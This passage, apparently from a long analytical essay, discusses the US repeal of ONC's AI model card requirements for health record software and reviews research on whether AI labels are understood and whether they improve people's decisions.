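The rule's coverage was also limited. Vendors of certified software had to provide fields for the source attributes of predictive tools that a hospital built or bought from another company, but they didn't have to fill them in. A hospital comparing its record vendor's sepsis alert with one from a start-up might therefore have had a card for only one. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an online handbook, says hospitals must fill in the fields for tools they build. This may be sensible advice, but it seems to overstate the rule, which bound software vendors.

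### The reasons for repeal

The office, by then called ASTP/ONC, published its proposal on December 29, 2025, as part of a larger deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a summary of the proposal, lists 34 of the programme's 60 criteria for removal and seven for revision. One of the revisions would end the model card requirements.

Part of the case for removing the cards was a change in AI policy, unrelated to whether the cards worked. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and told agencies to review the actions they had taken under it. The full proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), acknowledges that the office first proposed the cards more than six months before the revoked order. But it argues that the two had similar goals and that removing the cards would comply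 with the new policy. The office might therefore have proposed removing the cards even if there had been good evidence for them.

The proposal also made several claims, with little data, about how the cards had worked in practice. It stated that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes during care. It cited an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents the vendors that had to produce the cards. These vendors had an obvious interest in the outcome, and the requirement was less than four months old at the time. The claim is still plausible, because a nurse with a sick patient has even less time to read a card than the impatient analyst whom Crisan and colleagues interviewed.

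ASTP/ONC then went further, writing that it had "no publicly available evidence" that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. But hospitals have little reason to report such use publicly. Vendors could probably have counted it, since the same proposal cites their figures for another feature, which helps clinicians update a patient's record with information from elsewhere. Epic's customers had used that feature to reconcile 66 million medications. The proposal gives no such count for the cards, so it doesn't establish that nobody read them.

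A high count of readers probably would not have kept the model card requirement in place either. ASTP/ONC wanted to stop requiring the feature for updating records because it was so widely used that vendors would keep it anyway. It wanted to stop requiring privacy tags for patient summaries partly because few products had them (35 or 36 of 707 certified products). Both proposals could follow from the principle that the government should require only useful things that the market would not supply. But a label that a few committees read closely might be one of those things, and a count of readers would not show that.

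The proposal cited no research showing that the cards had improved patient care, for instance by leading a hospital to drop an untested algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that the office's original belief in the cards' value "was incorrect". After less than a year, the evidence could support only the weaker conclusion that the benefits were unproven.

In 2024 ONC forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from sepsis alone, assuming that hospitals with better information would choose models that catch more cases. The forecast was shaky because it depended on hospitals reading the cards, understanding them and having a better model to buy. ASTP/ONC later treated the forecast as a failure without measuring how many hospitals had changed their sepsis model.

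The vendors made a better argument when they objected that the rule imposed strict requirements on certified record software but not on "the many other tech companies working in this space". This difference could distort a hospital's choice, because a vendor that disclosed the 60% might lose a sale to a start-up that disclosed nothing. Extending the requirement to those other companies would also have solved this problem, but ASTP/ONC agreed that it lacked the legal authority to treat similar products alike.

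Vendors also said that the requirements were expensive and held back innovation. The proposal's most concrete example of waste concerned a different part of the same criterion, which required vendors to support predictive tools that used any item in a national data standard, even a patient's phone number. ASTP/ONC proposed to fix this separately by shortening the list of items, which it could have done without changing the model card requirements.

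### The final rule and its critics

The public had until February 27, 2026 to comment. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the final rule appeared in the Federal Register on October 28 and takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few provisions that start on January 1. The card requirement will have lasted just under two years.

The office, once again called ONC, removed the source attributes and the duty to manage risk, as planned, but scaled back much of the rest of its plan. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the office removed 14 criteria, revised seven and kept 39, including basic privacy and security requirements that it had proposed to drop.

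Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. The proposal had said only that no public evidence of use existed, and the post gives no usage figures to support its claim that clinicians rarely opened the cards.

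According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the comments opposed removing the model card requirement, and some commenters argued that ONC had focused on the wrong readers. They said the cards were mainly for the teams that govern AI, buy software and look after patient safety, who could ask for a card before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's promises with the tool's performance. ONC acknowledged that transparency had value but removed the requirement.

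If the critics are right, one would expect very few people to read model cards. For example, if a hospital had 2,000 clinicians and only its five-person AI committee read the cards, about 0.25% of these people would ever have opened one, even though someone who had read the card would have reviewed every AI tool in the hospital. Counting how many bedside clinicians read the cards is therefore a fair test of whether cards help users directly, but not of whether they help through professional buyers.

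The critics' own evidence is thin, because people who comment on a proposed rule are not a representative sample and can oppose a repeal without having used a card. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, however, reports that HTI-1 led several major academic medical centres to adopt model cards in their AI governance programmes, and the appendix's own checklist for new clinical AI tools requires the source attributes. This suggests that the rule reached some of its intended readers, but not that it changed what they bought. As with banks, small institutions probably have fewer staff for this work.

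ONC estimated that HTI-5 would save $1.55 billion. Pennic explains that this is the present value of saving about $108 million a year indefinitely, discounted at 7% (108.1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,544). The total covers all the changes to the certification programme, so without a separate figure for the model cards, nobody can use it to judge whether the cards were worth their cost.

The EHR Association (2026) was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC predicts that lower barriers to entry will bring more competition and give hospitals and doctors more choice. That could well happen, but more choice helps a hospital only if it can tell the better tools from the worse ones. Buyers in Akerlof's used-car market had plenty of choice but couldn't judge the quality of the cars.

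### What a year of cards could have shown

A year was long enough to learn whether people opened the cards. ONC could have asked vendors to report how often the cards were viewed, each reader's job and the share of entries marked unavailable. It could also have asked a sample of hospitals whether a card had ever led them to reject a tool, change its settings or test it locally. HTI-1 did require software to export users' feedback on decision support tools, along with the action taken, the date and the place, but this recorded how people responded to an alert, not whether anyone had read the tool's card.

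It was much harder to find out whether the cards helped patients. The requirement took effect for all certified vendors at the same time, and nearly every hospital uses certified software, so there was no obvious comparison group. Comparing 2025 with 2024 would not have isolated the cards' effect, because AI tools were improving and hospitals were buying more of them. A fall in sepsis deaths, for example, could have come from better models or more nurses rather than from the cards.

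The cards could have had a worthwhile effect that was too small to see. Suppose they led one hospital in 20 to replace an alert that caught 60% of sepsis cases with one that caught 80%. Thousands of patients might benefit over time, but the average detection rate across all hospitals would rise by only one percentage point. At a single hospital with 600 cases a year, chance makes a measured rate of 60% uncertain by about four points either way. Many hospitals would also have had no reason to choose a new alert in 2025, since they don't replace their software every year.

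The HTI-1 rule may have had some effects before its requirement began, because vendors had about a year to prepare after the rule was final. A vendor that withdrew a weak model in 2024 to avoid publishing its results would have improved care without producing a model card. Finding such cases would require a list of the predictive tools each vendor offered before and after the rule.

ONC could have learned more by introducing the requirement for different kinds of tools at different times, in random order, and comparing how often hospitals tested, changed or dropped them. The gap in coverage that vendors complained about would also have allowed a rough comparison between tools that needed a card and similar tools from uncertified companies. Those companies differ in other ways, so the result would have been uncertain, but still better evidence than either side had.

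### What hospitals have left

Vendors have already built the screens and written the cards, and nothing stops them from maintaining both. The repeal is therefore a limited test of the theory that good sellers disclose voluntarily. If hospitals value the information, vendors with strong results should keep their cards up to date, and hospitals should start to be suspicious when a card is missing. If most cards disappear or go out of date in 2027, hospitals either didn't value them much or lacked the bargaining power to insist on them.

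Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, to require them again with every model update, and to do their own monitoring of the tools. Such contracts would also cover tools from uncertified companies, which HTI-1 did not. But each hospital would have to negotiate for information that all of them used to get automatically, which will be harder for small hospitals.

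Nonalgorithmic illustrates the value of monitoring with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers raised the share to 84% by approving more than half of those the AI had not. The vendors are paid partly from the savings on denials, which Nonalgorithmic considers the kind of fact the label existed to reveal. The label might not have revealed it, because the source attribute on funding covers who paid to develop a tool, not how its vendor makes money from the decisions. Reviewers' records of the system in use were more informative here than a card would have been.

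The federal nondiscrimination rule still requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Hospitals could previously find out which of these characteristics a tool used from its source attributes, but vendors no longer have to supply that information.

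The Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include health systems and technology companies, publishes a free, voluntary template called the Applied Model Card. It covers many of the same topics as HTI-1, including intended uses, warnings, training data and measures of usefulness, fairness and safety. A shared template makes it easier for a vendor to answer many hospitals at once, and companies outside the certification programme can use it too. But a vendor with poor results can decline to fill it in, and the hospital's only remedy is to buy a different product.

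The FDA regulates AI tools that count as medical devices. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommended that their labelling explain what the AI does, what data it was built on, how well it performs and what its limits are, and it included an example of a model card. Such guidance does not bind manufacturers. Many decision tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's review. By law, one condition for that exemption is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a tool's recommendations. A vendor that wants to keep a tool exempt may therefore have a reason to explain how it works, even without a rule that prescribes the 31 items.

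## Whether readers understand the labels

Hospital staff who opened the card for their sepsis alert could still have misread it. Someone understands a label if they can work out what its figures mean for their own case and tell what the figures leave out. Understanding a label is different from trusting the product or choosing well. One manager may understand that an alert misses 40% of cases and buy it anyway because it is cheap, while another may misread two cards and pick the better alert by luck. The most direct way to measure understanding is to ask questions with right and wrong answers, but researchers studying AI labels more often ask people whether a label seems clear.

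### A short card against a full report

An impact assessment describes the risks and benefits of one particular use of AI. These reports tend to be long and technical, so in *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tried to condense them into a card. They began with three hour-long focus groups, with 12 people in total: five AI developers, three compliance experts and four members of the public. Participants read a report on an imaginary system that finds crime hotspots in security-camera footage, and each sketched a card for it.

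The researchers drew eight requirements from these sessions. Five concern content: the data, the models, the benefits, the risks with their remedies, and how to report a problem. The other three are plain communication, a format that also works for people with impaired sight, and symbols that suit different cultures. Simplifying the card was difficult. The team dropped its icons for types of data because they would clutter the card, and replaced one-letter codes for a system's legal risk level because they were too vague. Even with phrases of about 11 words at most, an early version required the reading level of a 16- or 17-year-old.

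The researchers then tested the finished card online with 235 people in the United States, including 105 members of the public who matched the census by age, sex and race. Everyone wrote two emails, one using a card and one using a longer report with the same kinds of information. One email was about a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and the other about cameras that read number plates in a car park. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, advising for or against the system. Members of the public wrote to the company using the system, either to thank the company or to ask it to remove the system.

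| | 65 developers | 65 compliance experts | 105 members of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality with the report (1 to 5) | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email quality with the card | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Arguments per email with the report | 2.61 | 2.95 | 1.57 |
| Arguments per email with the card | 3.53 | 3.26 | 2.34 |
| Time with the report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Time with the card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
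| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

The card cut the total time, including writing the email, by 17% to 25%, and raised quality by at least a point in every group. Members of the public with the card wrote better emails than developers and compliance experts with the report. The format seems to have mattered more than expertise, although the public's task was slightly different.

Email quality is an imperfect measure of understanding, however. Two of the researchers rated the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They looked for a description of how the system would be used, a clear recommendation, risks, remedies and good writing. An email needed at least two risks and two remedies to earn a 3, and more than two of each to earn a 4. The card lists risks and remedies side by side in one table, so a writer could copy several without knowing how the system works,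 while a reader of the report had to find them first.

The ratings are therefore good evidence that the card makes arguments easier to find and use, but weaker evidence that the writers understood them. They also don't show which recommendation was right, since emails for and against a system scored about equally. One developer found the card "a little simple" and suspected that something was missing, and a member of the public complained that a filled-in box in its grid did not explain anything.

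### What people misread on a rating label

Interviews are better at revealing particular misunderstandings. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 volunteers by video call. Fourteen were men, and five were former colleagues of the researchers. The researchers asked about each person's work, showed them a rating label for one image-recognition model, and then added a second label to compare. Later they showed other documents about the first model, including a research paper, a model card and a blog post. Even without a test, the volunteers' comments revealed mistakes that the researchers would have missed by only asking whether the labels were clear.

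The label gives a figure for "corrupted robustness", which measures how well the model performs on altered images. One interviewee took this to mean that the model "hallucinates very little", but hallucination is a concern about chatbots, not these image classifiers. Several noticed the icons' colours only when the second label appeared. Another interviewee asked what green was supposed to mean for a user. The colours compare a model with other models, so a green icon does not mean the model is good enough for a particular job.

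Some people also doubted figures they understood. Two questioned whether the measurements could capture what the model is like to use, and one of them preferred to test models personally. That seems sensible, because the results on the label come from somebody else's pictures.

The overall grade also caused trouble. One interviewee asked how much accuracy and power use each counted toward it. This matters because the less accurate of the two models on the labels got an A and the more accurate one a C. On 1,000 test pictures, the A model would make about 368 mistakes and the C model about 187, but the A model would save roughly 1,030 joules, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for less than two minutes. Someone who thinks an A means "usually right" would choose the A model without noticing this trade, which few people who needed accurate results would accept.

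Changing the weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose LoanScreen scores 60 out of 100 for correctness and 95 for energy efficiency, and a rival scores 90 and 45. With equal weights, LoanScreen wins by 77.5 to 67.5. If correctness counts for three-quarters of the grade, the rival wins by 78.75 to 68.75. A reader who sees only the overall grades cannot tell which weights produced them. Separate grades for correctness and energy efficiency would avoid the problem and take up little more space.

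The test's name, "ImageNet (ILSVRC2012)", also confused interviewees without a background in image recognition. In this test a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and the label's "Top1 Accuracy" counts only its first guess. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, so the A model's 63% is a considerable achievement. LoanScreen's 92% barely beats approving every applicant, but a reader who doesn't know the tests will probably find it more impressive.

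Even a high score on a familiar test can mislead readers. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a paper on AI in emergencies, warns that people with no experience of evaluation may assume a high score means critical errors are no longer a concern. A translation program might get 99 words in 100 right and still drop the "not" from "do not drink the water".

MLCommons took this risk seriously when it designed a safety benchmark that grades AI systems. *AILuminate* (2025) lists among the benchmark's hazards that users may misunderstand what it covers or be unable to connect a score with how a system will behave in the real world. Its remedies include aiming the benchmark at professionals and stating publicly that it is not a tool for consumers. This is an honest response, but simple grades are supposed to be the format that consumers can use.

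### What patients want to know about a heart monitor

Patients are even less likely than software buyers to know what a test result means. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, 2026) studied labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. The 340 participants were American volunteers who had recently seen a doctor. In one experiment, they compared 16 pairs of labels and chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each piece of information raised the chance that they chose a device.

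| Information on the label | Trust | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator has approved the device | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Performance is high rather than low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| The patient's own doctor or nurse verifies the results | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| The device improves on usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| The company shares data only if patients opt in, rather than unless they opt out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
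| Medical experts endorse the device | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Validation was external rather than internal | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Safety checks are proactive rather than reactive | 0.1 (not significant) | 0.7 (not significant) |

External validation had surprisingly little effect, although it can be one of the most useful facts on a medical label, as the sepsis example showed. Zhu suggests that patients may find such details too abstract. They may also have assumed that someone had already checked the device's safety and validation, because the researchers told them to imagine that their doctor had recommended it.

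In the other experiment, each patient rated four labels one at a time. In 84% of the ratings, patients agreed that the label was easy to understand, but in 27% they agreed that reading it was too mentally demanding. Zhu concludes that a lack of understanding did not explain the patients' preferences. That goes further than the evidence allows, because the survey didn't test whether patients understood the labels.

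Some participants seem not to have understood the labels. High performance raised willingness to use the device by 21.4 points among patients with high health literacy, but by only 7.7 points among those with low health literacy. Patients with low health literacy may have understood the figures and cared less about them, but more likely they understood them less well. About 78% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so the general public would probably find the labels harder to understand.

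The labels gave two performance figures, one for patients who have atrial fibrillation and one for those who don't. A patient can understand both and still misjudge what an alert means. Suppose the app detects 90% of people with the condition and gives no alert to 95% of people without it. The table shows the results for 10,000 wearers from each of two groups.

| | Younger adults, 1% with the condition | Older patients, 10% with the condition |
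|---|---|---|
| People with atrial fibrillation | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 900 |
| False alerts | 495 | 450 |
| Chance that an alert is correct | 15% | 67% |

For the younger adults, 90 alerts are correct and 495 are false, so the chance that an alert is correct is 90 ÷ (90 + 495), or about 15%. So many younger adults are healthy that even a 5% error rate produces far more false alerts than correct ones. A young wearer who has read the label might easily think that an alert means a 90% or 95% chance of having the condition.

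Overall accuracy would not help, because the app is correct for 95% of the younger adults, while a watch that never gave an alert would be correct for 99%. The app may still be worth using, since an alert only tells people to talk to their doctor.

A better label might read, "Of 100 people your age who get an alert, about 15 have atrial fibrillation." Bogucka and colleagues cite research showing that, for people who struggle with numbers, frequencies such as "3 out of 10" are more helpful than percentages. They also cite a study in which people without technical training better understood a table of a model's right and wrong predictions after researchers redesigned it using terms from the situation at hand. But the same watch would need a different sentence for older patients, so the label's writer has to know who will wear the watch.

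### Feeling that a label is clear

In an experiment on hiring software, Kalff and Simbeck (2025, *Explained, yet misunderstood*) measured both how clear people found the information and whether they understood it. They showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, then a version with one of three kinds of explanation. The managers rated each version for qualities such as clarity, usefulness and trustworthiness, and judged five factual statements about it, for example that the person in second place had more suitable skills. They could answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell", so the test also covered whether they noticed when information was missing.

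All three explanations raised the managers' ratings, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but they did not generally lead to more correct answers. Managers with low AI literacy who saw "what if" explanations fell from 2.93 correct answers out of five to 2.36. Managers with high AI literacy improved from 1.98 to 3.35 when the dashboard highlighted the features that mattered most. However, this group had done unusually badly on the original dashboard, only slightly better than the 1.7 expected from guessing, so part of the gain may just be a return to normal. The managers had also assessed their own AI literacy, and some may have been overconfident.

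These explanations appeared inside a product rather than in labels published with it, but they show how an explanation can make people feel better informed without helping them answer questions. The same could be true of the patients who found the heart monitor's label easy to understand, and of the analysts who preferred the interactive model card that Crisan and colleagues designed. Bogucka and colleagues cite another example, in which non-experts considered a short model card more understandable than a long one. Such opinions are still useful for finding bad labels, because a label that people call confusing probably is, but a test is needed to check whether people understand a label they call clear.

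For LoanScreen, one test question might be, "Out of 100 self-employed applicants under 25, how many would get the right recommendation?" Another might be whether the program is equally accurate for all ethnic groups, and the correct answer would be that the card doesn't give this information. Some participants should answer without the card, to show how much people would get right anyway. Researchers could also record how easy people found the card, as *Explanation Navigator* (2026) did alongside its comprehension test of 316 people who read AI explanations.

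### Labels with layers

Short labels can leave out too much and long ones can be hard to read, so one compromise is a layered label, with a few facts on top and more detail for anyone who wants it. The impact assessment card follows this design, with a code that readers can scan to open the full report. Fischer and colleagues' interviewees suggested a second page to explain the measurements, or a dashboard that shows only what is relevant to the user.

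In *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), eight of 20 participants also envisioned interactive formats, such as expandable cards and AI tools that answer questions about privacy. They mostly wanted these for deciding whether to start using a product, when they preferred a quick answer to a long document.

ImpactBench, a public platform that tests how chatbots affect people's wellbeing, presents its results in an unusually large number of layers. The top layer ranks models and profiles each one's psychological, physical and social effects. Below that are scores for individual behaviours, followed by the transcripts behind those scores. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, call the summaries "AI nutrition labels" and intend them for people such as parents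 and teachers, who rarely read technical papers.

One of ImpactBench's headline results is that, across ten models, chatbots avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the evaluations. The figure comes from simulated conversations, each designed to test for a particular behaviour, so it does not estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use. A parent who opened a few transcripts in the lower layers would probably realise this, but one who read only the top layer might conclude that nearly half of a child's conversations with a chatbot will be harmful. Human experts mostly agreed with ImpactBench's automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which supports the scores but does not show that parents will interpret them correctly.

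Many readers will never reach the lower layers. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a tool that warns people when a chatbot is manipulating them. In early tests, people paid most attention to warnings inside the conversation and less to those that took more effort to open. The designers therefore kept one warning that everyone had to see and made further explanations optional. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) recommends "Learn more" links for details about privacy, but cautions that collapsed information may be harder to find and less clear.

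If one reader in five opened each further layer, only 4% would reach the third. Anything that could change a decision therefore belongs in the top layer. For LoanScreen, that includes the 68% figure for young self-employed applicants and the warning against using the tool for mortgages. The confidence interval and the description of the test data can go lower down. A vendor would probably rather put the 92% on top and the 68% two clicks away, so a layered label may need rules about what the top layer must include.

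Interactive labels can also adjust their figures to the reader, which printed ones cannot. Wearers of the heart monitor could enter their age and see how many alerts in 100 would be correct for people in their age group, without having to do the calculation. A younger adult would see 15 and an older patient 67.

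## Whether labels lead to better decisions

A loan officer can fully understand LoanScreen's card and still approve and refuse the same applications as before. To find out whether a label improves decisions, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others, then compare how many decisions each group gets right. They have run several such experiments with AI since 2024. The labels they tested were much shorter than a model card, usually a single figure or sentence, and most were hard to miss.

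### Choosing among ten AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, simulated a market with good and bad AI systems, much like the one in the lemons argument. Each of their 330 participants made ten decisions about whether a photograph of skin showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer by themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. They earned 30 coins (about ten cents) for a right answer, and found out after every decision whether it was right. Ten new systems then replaced the old ones, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it.

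Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw each system's accuracy on a test. Every good system scored about 90%, but so did a third of the bad ones, which represented products that do well on a benchmark and fail on new cases. The other bad systems scored about 65%. Another group, in the market with nine bad systems, also saw whether each system had high-quality training data, which was enough to identify the good system with certainty.

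Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system with the high figure is good:

P(good | high figure) = (1 − λ)γ ÷ [(1 − λ)γ + λβ]

Here λ is the share of bad systems, γ is the chance that a good system has the high figure (1 in this experiment) and β is the chance that a bad system has it (1/3). If six systems in ten are bad, the chance that a system with the high figure is good is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3), or 2/3. The four good systems and two of the six bad ones have the high figure, so four of the six systems with that figure are good.

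That is enough to make delegation worthwhile. The researchers assumed that people would be right 55% of the time on their own, which earns 16.5 coins per decision on average. A good system earns 27 coins and a bad one 4.5, so a system picked at random earns 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins, 3 fewer than the person would earn alone. A system with the high figure earns 2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5 = 19.5 coins, 3 more than the person would earn alone.

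| | 3 in 10 bad | 6 in 10 bad | 9 in 10 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a system with the high figure is good | 88% | 67% | 25% |
| Expected gain from delegating without labels | +3.8 coins | −3 coins | −9.8 coins |
| Expected gain from delegating to a system with the high figure | +7.7 coins | +3 coins | −6.4 coins |
| Decisions that people actually delegated, with or without accuracy labels | 60% | 48% | 33% |
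| Extra right answers per ten decisions with accuracy labels | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 (not significant) |

(Erlei and colleagues print slightly different expected gains for the first and last markets, but those do not follow from the shares of bad systems they describe.)

People used the accuracy figures well when picking a system. Without the figures, they picked bad systems about as often as chance would predict. In the middle market, the regression results suggest that the labels reduced the share of delegated decisions that went to bad systems from about 60% to 37%. People had little room to do better, because even someone who always chose a system with the high figure would have got a bad one a third of the time. In the worst market, three of the four systems with the high figure were bad, so reading the labels more carefully would not have helped.

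The labels made no significant difference to how often people delegated to the AI. Delegating hurt their results in the worst market, where a typical participant without full information should never have used the AI. People with accuracy labels seem to have looked for the best system without considering whether it was good enough to use. Similarly, a lender comparing ten poor products might buy the best one when it should buy none.

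The experiment probably exaggerates the value of labels, because few real products are as bad as its bad systems, which answered yes-or-no questions correctly only 15% of the time, far less often than guessing would. In the middle market, following the label was worth 6 coins more per decision than picking a system at random. If the bad systems had been right half the time, the difference would have been about 3 coins.

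### Good systems that people leave unused

The people with full information could always find a system that was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. They still got about three more answers right in every ten than people without labels. If they had delegated every decision to such a system, they could have expected 27 right answers out of 30, about five more than they averaged.

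This group had only 30 people, and they had to hover over the systems to find the only good one among ten, so some may have been saving effort. Erlei and colleagues suggest other reasons, including overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI.

An online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) offers some support for overconfidence. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overestimated their own judgement than because they underestimated the AI. A label describes only the AI, so it can do little about this. The researchers propose letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and leaving the uncertain ones to people, who would still see its prediction.

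Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also made little use of a good system. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. If it did equally well on these questions, participants could have gained another 26 percentage points by always following it. Adding explanations of the AI's answers did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%.

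LoanScreen's card gives its accuracy for young self-employed applicants, which is 68%, but a loan officer also needs to know their own accuracy for that group to decide whether to follow its recommendations. An officer with 60% accuracy should follow them, while one with 75% accuracy should ignore them. Most officers probably don't know their own accuracy. The lender could measure it by scoring their past decisions, at least for approved loans, and then show each officer both figures.

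### Advisers that are worse than people expect

Labels seem more useful for stopping people from following a bad system. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Each of the 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could switch to it. The computer then picked one transcript at random, and participants earned $3 if their final answer to it was right.

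The AI's guesses all came from the language model GPT-4. The researchers grouped the transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five, making its accuracy 20%, 40% or 60%. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. About half the participants learned the AI's accuracy before choosing their final answers.

| Adviser's accuracy | Right answers before and after advice, accuracy hidden | Right answers before and after advice, accuracy disclosed | Switched to the AI's answer, hidden | Switched to the AI's answer, disclosed |
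|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.1% → 25.5% | 25.5% → 25.1% | 21.5% | 13.6% |
| 40% | 39.8% → 37.5% | 41.8% → 44.0% | 24.3% | 17.1% |
| 60% | 37.4% → 47.9% | 36.2% → 46.2% | 24.9% | 22.9% |

Advice from an adviser that was right only 20% of the time lowered people's scores by 4.6 percentage points when they did not know its accuracy, and by almost nothing when they did. An adviser that was right 60% of the time raised scores by about ten points whether or not people knew its accuracy. The changes with the 40% adviser were small enough to be due to chance.

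The reason seems to be that people expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever adviser they had. Only people whose adviser was less accurate than that learned something new from the label. A label on LoanScreen would probably be most useful to lenders who assume the program works equally well for everyone.

The benefit of disclosing the bad adviser's accuracy is uncertain, because both groups ended up right about 25% of the time. The group that learned the accuracy had fewer right answers to lose, because it had scored lower before seeing any advice. The drop in the switching rate, from 21.5% to 13.6%, is better evidence that disclosure changed what people did. The result may also depend on details of the experiment. In extra sessions, asking people to predict the AI's accuracy before they saw its guesses was enough to significantly change how often they switched to the bad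 adviser's answer.

Overconfidence limited how much the good adviser helped here too. People who knew that it was right 60% of the time could have scored 60% by always following it, but they scored only 46.2%. On average, they were also about 60% confident in their own guesses, although only 36.2% of those guesses were right, so most of them presumably saw little reason to switch.

### One figure for every case, or a figure for each

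Knowing a system's overall accuracy helps people decide whether to use it, but not which of its answers to doubt. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared overall accuracy with information about which answers to doubt. Its 272 participants saw census details such as age, education and working hours for 40 Californians, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

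| Help from the AI | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Its prediction | 79.0% |
| Its prediction, after a statement that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Its prediction and its confidence in that prediction | 82.5% |
| Its prediction, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The statement about overall accuracy added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. It could not have helped much, because people were nearly as accurate as the AI and would have gained only two points by following it every time. The case-by-case figures allowed people to do better than either they or the AI could alone, by following the AI where it was probably right and using their own judgement elsewhere.

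According to the paper's abstract, information about the AI's general performance improved people's scores, but only the two groups with case-by-case figures did significantly better than people without AI. That comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the people without AI separately and did not assign them at random. People who saw the AI's confidence as well as its predictions scored 3.5 points higher than those who saw only its predictions, a difference just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

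The last row of the table is close to a model card's breakdown by group, except that people saw the relevant figure as they made each decision. LoanScreen could likewise show "right for 68% of applicants like this one" beside a recommendation. The officer would no longer have to find the card, remember it and match the applicant to the right row.

Case-by-case figures can also mislead people. The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 Californians, and Behzad and colleagues chose four of these errors from cases where its figures were high. People who saw the figures were more likely to accept those four errors than people who saw only the predictions, and less likely to accept the other four, where the figures were low.

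People may also pay little attention to what a figure measures. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI that answered questions about pictures and explained its answers. People saw a score for the quality of each explanation. For some of them, the researchers kept the same scores but labelled them as a different quality or as "AI confidence". This made almost no difference to how often people decided correctly or accepted the AI's wrong answers. If lenders read labels the same way, a vendor could impress them with a "95%" that measured something other than accuracy.

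### Warnings about errors and flattery

The wording of an accuracy figure may matter even when the facts are the same. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people classified images of tissue from imaginary patients. The rule was easy to see because it depended on whether dark or light cells were more common. They classified 60 images with an AI's help and then 25 on their own. The AI kept making the same type of mistake, so the researchers could also test whether people continued to make it without the AI.

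In the first experiment, some of the 175 participants learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some learned nothing about its accuracy. People who saw the error rate were less likely than those who saw the accuracy rate to follow the AI's wrong suggestions or adopt its bias. Earlier research is mixed. Vicente and Matute cite two studies by Kim and Song in which both wordings made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations, with no difference between them. Still, the wording is easy to change, and LoanScreen's card could state that the program is wrong about 32% of young self-employed applicants.

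In the second experiment, which had 198 participants, a general warning that AI can make mistakes and be biased also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In the third, people who used the AI made more errors than a group that worked without it, even if they had read the warning.

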